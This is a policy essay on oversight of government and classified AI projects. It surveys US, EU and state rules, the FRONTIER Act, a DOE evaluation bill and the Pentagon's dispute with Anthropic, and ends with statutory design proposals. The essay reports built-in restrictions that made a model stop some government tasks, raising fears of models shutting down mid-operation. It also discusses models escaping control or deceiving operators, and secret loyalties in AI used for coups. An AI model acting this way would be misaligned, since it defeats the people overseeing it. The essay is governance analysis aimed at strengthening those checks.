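Most agencies follow AI rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, and someone in the agency who did not build the system must review the assessment. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these steps but must report the waiver to OMB. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, sets rules for buying AI.

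This is self-regulation with some central supervision. The reviewer works for the agency that wants the system, much as DOE's program offices approve the safety basis of plants they need. OMB can ask questions, but it is a budget office and doesn't test models. The memoranda also don't cover national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence, weapons and military command systems.

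In October 2024, President Biden issued a memorandum with a separate framework for those systems. The framework banned some uses of AI, required agencies to test others, and again let each agency's chief AI officer grant waivers. Trump ordered a review of Biden's AI policies in January 2025, and it isn't clear how much of the framework agencies still follow.

A Defense Department directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but those officials work for the department that wants the weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a board that can waive internal requirements that slow AI adoption, unless a statute imposes them. DOE could likewise revise its safety orders, because an agency can withdraw a rule it wrote for itself.

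The nearest thing to an outside reviewer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes it as the government's voluntary testing ground. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order shortly before 4 June 2026 for voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced new AI models. Commerce doesn't run weapons programmes, so CAISI has some independence from the Pentagon and DOE. But a voluntary review requires the developer's consent, and CAISI can't stop anyone from using a model that does badly.

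### Europe's exclusions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest AI law in force. It defines a provider of AI to include a "public authority, agency or other body", so European governments can't avoid it by building a system themselves. But Article 2 excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a company.

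Because of the word "exclusively", the act still applies to a hospital's use of a system that a company also sells to an army. It also applies if the army later passes a military system to the police for ordinary law enforcement. Another exclusion, for systems and models built solely for scientific research, would probably cover much of the work at a government laboratory.

The act isn't a general licensing system either. Providers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance with the law. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need the Commission's approval to begin. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, which resembles the power to suspend a licence.

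The act's preamble gives two reasons for excluding defence: national security is the member states' responsibility under the EU's treaties, and international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. The first is a real limit on the EU's powers. The second is weaker, because international law deals mostly with what a state may do to others in war and does little to address whether a model is secure against theft or likely to escape its operators' control.

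The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. It covers the work of public authorities and of companies acting for them. But a country "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it. The treaty sets principles for national laws and does not create a licence.

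### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed the main American laws on frontier AI. All three require disclosure, and Illinois also requires audits, but none requires a licence.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A company that supplies the Pentagon must still publish its safety framework, but the framework need not cover what the Pentagon might lawfully do with the model. The contract exemption could also let them override part of the law by agreeing to conflicting terms.

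New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

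A state can't apply any of these laws to a federal laboratory without permission from Congress, which has given none for AI. The laws are also aimed at businesses, and a test based on annual revenue doesn't suit a federally funded laboratory.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft they released in June. The research institute LawAI called that draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but did not expect it to pass in that form. LegiScan (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

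The bill has three levels of duties. Any developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish a report when it releases the model and tell Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years must also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor and register. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue need ongoing assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private body that Commerce licenses.

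The auditors at the top level therefore need a licence, but the developers don't. A large developer must have a current registration to operate a frontier model, but to register it only has to provide names, addresses and owners and pay a fee. The bill doesn't let Commerce refuse a registration on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

Commerce would have a stronger power in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continues. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day. This power would let a regulator stop a private AI project much as CDC stopped the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick.

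The emergency power would be much harder to use against a government project, because it depends on the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The exclusion clearly covers a cyberattack that the military lawfully carries out with a model, but less clearly covers a model that escapes control while an agency is using it lawfully. If the exclusion is read narrowly, the escape is the model's behaviour and not the government's activity. If it is read broadly, the risk comes from a lawful government project and Commerce has no power over it. The Justice Department would probably decide which reading applies, at least until a case reached court.

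The exclusion also depends on who decides what is lawful, which inside the executive branch is again the Justice Department. The Pentagon's agreement with the seven companies uses the same standard, "lawful operational use". Lawfulness is a poor substitute for a safety review because a project can be lawful and still unsafe, as many of DOE's old plants were.

An emergency order has another gap. It applies to the developer's own conduct and binds the developer, its affiliates and any "person" who knowingly acts with them. If the Defense Department already has a copy of the model on its own network, the order could cut off the company's updates and support. But a federal department is probably not a "person" here, so it could keep using the copy.

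The bill covers some classified work by private companies. A developer that supplies a model in secret for national-security reasons can delay publishing its report, but it must send the report to Commerce by the time it hands over the model. Commerce would then know that the model exists, which regulators can't expect with many secret programmes. The delay lasts until the developer first releases the model without such secrecy, which may never happen if the government remains the only customer.

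Companies would also have to report a loss of control over a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). These duties don't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, so the federal exclusion doesn't remove them. But a company might not know about an incident on a classified network unless its customer disclosed it. And although auditors have a right to unredacted material, the bill doesn't provide for their security clearances.

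It is unclear whether the bill applies to a national laboratory. The bill defines a frontier developer as an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a large enough model, and it does not define entities to include federal agencies. Courts usually presume that a general word such as "person" excludes the federal government, and they might treat "entity" the same way. But private contractors run most of DOE's laboratories, and the bill has no exemption for them like the one in the Atomic Energy Act. A contractor that trained such a model might therefore count as a developer, even if DOE paid for everything. DOE could argue that the model was never "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". Congress could settle the question either way by adding a sentence to the bill.

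### A proposal to evaluate AI at DOE

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would make the Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for testing advanced AI. In 2023 the same two senators had proposed that AI companies get a licence from an independent oversight body, so the newer bill retreats from both licensing and independent oversight.

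Under the bill, DOE would have 90 days to set up a programme for classified testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and supply their code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could release an advanced model for use in interstate or foreign commerce without complying, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. DOE would look for signs that a model might escape control, deceive its operators or help an enemy make weapons. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

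Under the bill covered in Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), a developer complies by taking part in DOE's evaluation and handing over what DOE asks for, and it then receives a report on the results. The bill contains no pass mark and gives DOE no power to refuse a release, although the article reported that companies could not release a model until it met the bill's safety criteria. Licensing appears only as something that DOE must consider in a plan for Congress, due within 360 days.

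The bill covers any "person" who builds, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system for use in commerce, with no exemption for defence or national security. A company that adapted its model for the Pentagon would probably have to take part, because selling to the government is still commerce and the bill counts any access outside the company's custody as a release. In this respect it is stricter than the FRONTIER Act. But the bill doesn't define "person" to include federal agencies, so it probably leaves out models that the government trains itself.

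There are good reasons to choose DOE. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill, notes that DOE's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and that NNSA has its own classified computers. A tester needs to know how to build a nuclear weapon to find out whether a chatbot would help someone do it, and few people outside NNSA have that knowledge. NNSA has already tested commercial models for this risk. DOE's staff also have the clearances to examine a model on a classified network, and most private auditors don't.

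The objection is that DOE now builds AI as well. The presidential order on the Genesis Mission directs it to develop models and to form partnerships with the companies whose systems it would evaluate. A harsh report on a partner's model could delay DOE's own programme. DOE would also receive the weights and training data of companies whose models compete with those from its laboratories. The bill asks the department to propose options for controlling superintelligent AI, "including potential nationalization". If Congress nationalised AI development, DOE and its laboratories would be an obvious choice to run it, so the department would be advising on a large expansion of its own role.

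The senators' bill would create the same conflict in AI that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. Less would be at stake at first, because DOE would only test and advise. The conflict would become more serious if Congress adopted licensing and put the same office in charge of it.

The idea of combining the two jobs predates this bill. According to AGORA's summary, the *Department of Energy AI Act* would have funded a DOE programme to develop AI models and evaluate the risks of AI, at $2.4 billion a year for five years. It did not pass. Since then, Trump has given DOE the development work by executive order, and the senators have proposed giving it the evaluation.

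Judged by the five elements of oversight, DOE would have the expertise and a strong ability to review private models, but little independence in judging its partners and none in judging its own laboratories. It could penalize only companies that refused to take part, and the public would see little because much of the testing would be classified. The bill calls for independent third-party assessments "to the extent feasible". These could help if DOE used them on its own models, but the bill doesn't require it to.

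Commerce, the choice in the FRONTIER Act, doesn't build frontier models, so it has less of a stake in any particular one. But promoting American business is one of its main tasks, and it knows far less about nuclear weapons.

### Anthropic's draft and the White House accord

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

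The draft requires outside evaluations but does not require developers or evaluators to be licensed. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce would have to ask a federal court to block a model. The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators.

A court order has an advantage when the government is the customer, because a judge doesn't answer to the President. But Commerce would have to bring the case, and the President could tell it not to. That might happen if the Pentagon depended on the model, even if the model were dangerous.

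The White House has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Vice President praised the administration's choice to work with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

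According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies in the accord have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their controls are due by the end of January 2027. The standards could help with classified models if the auditors have clearances and the companies let them inspect those models. But no federal laboratory or department has promised to accept an auditor for its own AI.

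### Three cases

The table applies each text to three models, all assumed to be large enough to meet any size threshold. The first comes from a government laboratory. The second is a company's public model, adapted for classified defence work. The third is a company's unreleased model that only the military uses. The European entries assume a European government.

| Text | What it requires | Government laboratory's model | Public model adapted for classified use | Unreleased model for the military only |
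|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk controls and disclosure; the Commission can restrict some models | Civil products yes; research and defence no | The public version only | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Principles for national law | Civil work yes; national security optional; defence no | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure | No | The company, but not risks from lawful federal use | Same |
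| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure | No | The company, but not the federal user | Same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure and audits | No | The company, but not the federal user | Same |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Testing by DOE before release | Probably not; a contractor's model is uncertain | Probably | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, audits, registration, emergency orders | Uncertain | The company, but not risks from lawful federal activity | Same; the public report could stay secret indefinitely |
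| Anthropic's draft | Evaluations; a court can block a model | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
| White House accord | Voluntary controls and audits | No | Only if the company includes it | Only if the company includes it |

Under the American texts, a company that sells to the Pentagon keeps most of its duties, so an AI developer can't escape regulation as completely as a DOE contractor escapes the NRC. But a government that trained its own model would have almost no duties under them. If Congress tightened the rules for companies without closing that gap, the government would have a reason to bring sensitive work in-house, and developers would have a reason to do their riskiest work under a government programme, as reactor companies now do with DOE.

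### What sponsors and critics make of the exemptions

The sponsors have offered little public defence of the federal exclusion. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists "lawful federal activity" as one of three exclusions from the definition of catastrophic risk, without giving a reason. California's law has the same three exclusions in the same order, so the drafters of the federal bill probably borrowed them.

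If so, they borrowed wording that has a much greater effect in a federal law. California could not have regulated the federal government anyway, but Congress can, as it did for hazardous waste at the weapons plants. The exclusion is therefore a policy choice in a federal bill, and it should be justified separately.

A safety agency that could suspend a military system might do so at a dangerous moment, and every additional person with access to a secret model could leak it. A weapon may also be intended to kill more than 50 people, so an ordinary definition of catastrophe doesn't fit military use. These points justify keeping a civilian regulator out of decisions about whom to attack, but they don't explain why nobody outside the Defense Department should check whether its model's weights are secure or whether the model follows its operators' instructions. The bill could exclude the intended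 effects of lawful military action and still cover accidents.

Hawley and Blumenthal presented their bill as a check on private companies. In its announcement, the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley (2025) warned that risks from "Big Tech companies" were growing "unchecked and underreported". The main objection at the time came from the White House, which said that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China (Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, 2025). That objection applies to regulating AI companies in general and has little to do with exemptions for the government.

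Critics of Anthropic's draft also concentrated on companies. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reported safety advocates' complaint that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim objected to the unlicensed evaluators, the need for a court order and the loss of state laws, but did not discuss government or classified models. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply of Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, that the draft didn't include everything the company would like to see in law. Stronger rules for companies would still not cover a government laboratory's own model.

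Some senators have sought to limit the government's own use of AI. In March 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, was drafting limits on AI in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, prompted by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Schiff saw an "urgent need for guardrails on how AI is used by the Defense Department", according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026), and was considering using the annual defence bill to pass them. Such limits would bind the government directly, whether or not it counts as a "person" or a "developer". But they restrict how the department uses AI, and someone would still have to check whether the systems are safe and whether the department complies.

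## What kind of outside check could work for government AI projects?

Nuclear and biological oversight offers several models for checking government AI. But AI differs from plutonium and anthrax in ways that affect how much harm an exemption could do and how well each model would work.

### How far the comparison holds

In 1946 the government owned the country's atomic facilities, so by exempting itself it exempted nearly the whole field. Today private companies build the strongest AI models, which makes an exemption easier to avoid because a regulator can examine a model at the company before any agency gets a copy. The regulator may have to work quickly, though, because a recent executive order will give parts of the government frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, an article from the research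 organisation Forethought.

Civilian and classified work often use the same model, so tests of the public version reveal something about the secret one, though the versions can differ. Anthropic's Claude Gov, for example, records risk scores for prompts but has no monitoring safeguard that can intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Sharing a model also makes secrecy more harmful. If a military user finds a serious fault on a classified network, hospitals and banks that run nearly the same model may never hear of it.

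Exempting an agency from licensing is more harmful when what it holds can be copied. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, much as someone could take a little from a vial of bacteria and grow more. If an exempt agency badly guards its copy of a licensed company's model, the thief gets everything the company was protecting, and no regulator can recall it. But inspectors could also test a copy in their own secure laboratory while the agency went on working, which nobody can do with a plutonium plant. The old objection that inspection interrupts defence work is therefore weaker for AI.

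AI also has no settled equivalent of a safety basis. A DOE contractor can calculate how much plutonium workers may safely keep in a room, but AI developers can't yet turn the results of their tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour into operating limits that reliably keep a model safe. At a hearing in May 2026, Judge Neomi Rao called Anthropic's model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In a parallel case, the government conceded that Anthropic's model was no riskier than other models of that kind.

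An exempt project would carry a risk that nobody has measured, and without that measurement a licensing body would struggle to justify refusing a licence. The body could start with things inspectors can already check, such as who can copy the model's weights, whether the system logs its use and whether operators can shut it down.

### The case for an exemption

Supporters of an exemption for government AI projects worry that licensing would be too slow. A licence that took two years would be useless for a model that is out of date in one, and a rival country's army would not need an American regulator's approval. They also worry about leaks, since each inspector would be another person with access to secret information.

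A general might also object that operational control belongs to the President and the Defense Department, not to a regulator who could switch off a system during a war. The acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, made a similar argument against a supplier's conditions in April 2026, when he wrote that operational control belonged to the President and the Defense Department, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk quoted the post).

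Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a broader case for government control in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). It predicted that the US government would eventually run a project to build superhuman AI. Aschenbrenner argued that start-ups could not protect such models from foreign spies, and that the government's chain of command and constitutional checks were better tested than a company's board.

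These are good reasons to keep a regulator out of decisions about targets and to make its reviews fast, but weaker reasons to have no regulator. The Defense Department already trusts outsiders with secret work. For example, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. That vetting took 18 months, so a regulator would need to start clearing its inspectors well before it had anything to inspect. Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on the checks that a broad exemption would weaken.

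### Accidents and the concentration of power

One argument against an exemption is that, at self-regulated sites, officials who needed a plant's output often knew about a hazard and kept the plant running anyway. An agency that depends on an AI system to meet a deadline would face the same temptation.

The other argument has no close nuclear parallel. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which AI that is more capable than people could help a small group seize power:

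- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone could build in a secret loyalty that is hard to detect.
- A few senior officials, in an AI project or the government, could keep the best systems for weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking to themselves.

Anyone planning a coup has so far needed many people to obey. In South Korea in 2024, several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. An army that relied on obedient AI would have fewer people in a position to refuse. Forethought adds that making AI safe in the usual sense would not help, because a system that faithfully follows its operator would also follow one who was staging a coup.

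This is a forecast about future systems, and no such coup has happened, but it affects who should oversee these projects. A competent regulator inside the executive branch may be good enough if the main danger is an accident, even if the President can dismiss its head. But it offers little protection if the danger is that the President or a defence secretary might misuse the system. In that case, Congress or the courts need to be able to see what is going on.

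Davidson and colleagues want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, increase oversight of frontier projects and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Forethought thinks a government-led project would probably begin in a crisis, when officials use whatever plan already exists. It therefore wants someone to write a plan now, with a governance board drawn from several groups, mandatory outside audits and an expiry date. It concedes that some rules would slow the government's adoption of AI, and it favours rules that reduce capability only slightly.

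### Four designs inside government

The table rates five possible checks on the five elements of oversight, assuming that Congress writes a reasonably good law for the first four.

| Design | Independence | Ability to review | Expertise | Enforcement power | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing commission with cleared inspectors | From the agencies, but not fully from the President | Strong | Congress would have to fund it from scratch | Can stop a project | Partial |
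| Advisory board | Same | Depends on the agency's cooperation | Good, if it can recruit | None | Partial |
| Inspection by another agency | Partial | Strong | Good, if that agency works with AI | Can stop a project | Weak |
| Inspector general reporting to Congress | Partial | Strong, with exceptions for defence | Weak on AI | None | Partial; Congress sees more |
| Limits in suppliers' contracts | Weak, because the supplier needs the customer | Very little on classified networks | Excellent | Can refuse to supply | Weak |

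The nuclear precedent for a licensing commission is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It worked well at the government's research reactor in Maryland, which it kept shut for two years after the 2021 accident, until it was satisfied. Its authority was never extended to the weapons plants, partly because of the cost of bringing old buildings and their paperwork into line with new rules. The government still has few large AI projects of its own, so licensing would be cheaper to introduce now than after a decade of exempt projects.

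The commission's main weakness is that, after the *Slaughter* ruling, the President can probably dismiss its members. Congress could not solve this by giving the job to GAO, a legislative-branch agency. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not give executive power to an officer it can remove, such as the head of GAO. A regulator can therefore have the power to stop government projects or real independence from the President, but probably not both. Judges have both, but they can act only when someone brings them a case. Forethought suggests that software could flag suspicious AI behaviour to a body like the court that reviews secret surveillance requests.

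An advisory board would be the easiest design to pass into law, and a defence department would probably resist it least. The safety board got results for two decades while DOE chose to accept its advice. Its loss of a quorum, and the denial of access since 2025, show how much it depended on DOE's willingness to do so. An AI board would be stronger with a trigger like the one in the 1987 Senate bill, which could have closed a plant if DOE set aside important safety advice for lack of money. Such a trigger would make the board's warnings harder to ignore without giving it a general power to issue orders.

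Inspection by another agency has worked better than one might expect when both agencies belong to the same government. CDC, for example, halted work at an important military laboratory at Fort Detrick. But the Select Agent Program missed the Army's live anthrax shipments for 12 years, and its record with its own parent departments' laboratories was less convincing.

A neutral inspector with the power to stop a project would be hard to find for AI, since DOE is developing its own models and the Commerce Department's testing centre has no such power. If DOE and the Pentagon inspected each other, each would know that a harsh report might bring one in return. Great Britain's Health and Safety Executive is a better model than CDC because it owns none of the laboratories it inspects.

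An inspector general works inside a department but reports to Congress as well as to the department's head. These offices have been useful after the event, as the NRC's was after the accident at the Maryland reactor, but they can't order a laboratory or a reactor to stop.

Inspectors general are also easy to remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including those of the Defense, Agriculture and Health departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. The Secretary of Defense can also block some investigations by that department's inspector general on national-security grounds, though Congress must be told. An inspector general could still be a good secondary check, especially if employees could safely report concerns to the office.

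### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also write limits on the government's use of a model into its contract. This needs no new law, and the supplier knows the model better than any inspector. In the nuclear weapons complex, DOE sets limits on its contractors and can rewrite them. AI companies have instead tried to set limits on the government, and Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is the main test of whether that works.

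US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these terms for some time, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department demanded the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run such weapons by itself and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include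 an "any lawful use" clause.

On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were understandable, but that the department had many other suppliers, none of whom would have a veto. He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

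Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The department formalized the supply chain designation in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk under the first law. It also found that the department was free to choose another supplier.

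On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the judges took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

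The legal question was whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The statute covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" to mean simply operate or control. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had in mind hostile actors who use deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department finds unreasonable (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)). CCIA, a trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the dissent's warning follows fairly directly from the majority's definition.

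The department's concern was reasonable, because a commander needs to know whether a system will work and voters can't remove a company's chief executive. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". But Anthropic's lawyer pointed out that a customer who distrusts a product can stop buying it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

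The rulings create a problem for suppliers whether they limit government use by contract or by technical means. The California court found that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit", because the company can't enforce it technically or directly see how the department uses Claude. Such a limit works only if the customer keeps its promise. A limit built into the model would hold without the customer's cooperation, but the appeals court's reasoning makes it easier to exclude a supplier as a risk for building one.

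On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

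Contracts would not be a dependable check even if Anthropic won completely. The department could still buy from a company that set fewer conditions, and a laboratory that trains its own model has no supplier to object. Buying from several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, guards against a hidden loyalty in one company's model but also makes any one company's refusal easier to ignore. In this case, contract limits did lead to the public learning what the Pentagon was asking for and to two courts examining it.

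### What a statute would need

The most promising combination is a licensing commission that can stop a project, with GAO auditing both the commission and the projects for Congress. GAO would have no power to give orders, but the President could not dismiss its head. Forethought also wants GAO to have more capacity to audit national-security AI, and points out that Congress has a regular chance to add such provisions to the defence and intelligence bills, which have to pass every year. The clauses below are meant for this combination, though most would strengthen an advisory board too. Their time limits are only illustrations.

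The commission should decide what it needs to see, including drafts, test results, usage logs and a working copy of the model. The law should state that its cleared inspectors have a need to know. Only the head of the department should be able to refuse a request, in writing and within ten days. The safety board has a strong legal right of access, but DOE faces no penalty when it refuses. The AI statute should therefore bar the department from putting the system to any new use during a dispute over access. Agencies should also have to keep full logs as federal records, as Forethought proposes, so that inspectors have something to examine.

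The commission should handle vacancies differently from the safety board. Members should stay until their successors take office, and senior career staff should keep the power to inspect and to suspend a licence if the commission has no quorum. Only a commission with a quorum should issue new licences. A department that needed a licence would then have a reason to press the White House to nominate someone, whereas DOE loses nothing when a seat on the safety board is empty. The President might use emergency exemptions instead, so the law has to limit those too.

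Deadlines should bind both sides. The commission might have 60 days to review a new model and ten to review a routine update, after which the agency could go ahead provisionally. That would ease much of the worry about delay, but it would be dangerous if the commission had too few staff to finish its reviews. If the department did not answer a request or a safety finding in time, the law should treat that as a refusal and automatically refer the matter to Congress, because DOE has been able to avoid formally refusing by not replying. In an emergency, only the President should be able to exempt a project, for perhaps 90 days at a time, and should have to give Congress the reasons. The air pollution law allowed exemptions of a year, but the limit should be shorter for AI because models change faster than power plants.

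Classified reports should go to named committees on fixed dates and cover every project, including special access programmes, even if only the committees' leaders may read about the most sensitive ones. A public version should come out the same day. It could leave out technical details but should always give the numbers of licensed systems, serious incidents, refusals of access and presidential exemptions. The department should have to justify each deletion, so that a sensitivity review could not delay the whole report, as one delayed the safety board's reports in 2026. Employees and contractors with clearances also need a protected way to take concerns to those committees.

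The clause on private contractors should first define "developer" and "person" to expressly include federal agencies and the companies that run their laboratories, and it should not exempt work "for the account of" the government. The duties should apply to anyone who holds a copy of the model's weights, so that a suspension covers the copy on a military network as well as the company's own. An agency that finds a dangerous fault in a model should have to tell the commission, which could warn the supplier and other users without revealing the mission.

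The same clause should protect suppliers that disclose their limits before they sign. The Pentagon could still reject those limits and buy elsewhere, but it could not use a law against sabotage to exclude a company for insisting on them.
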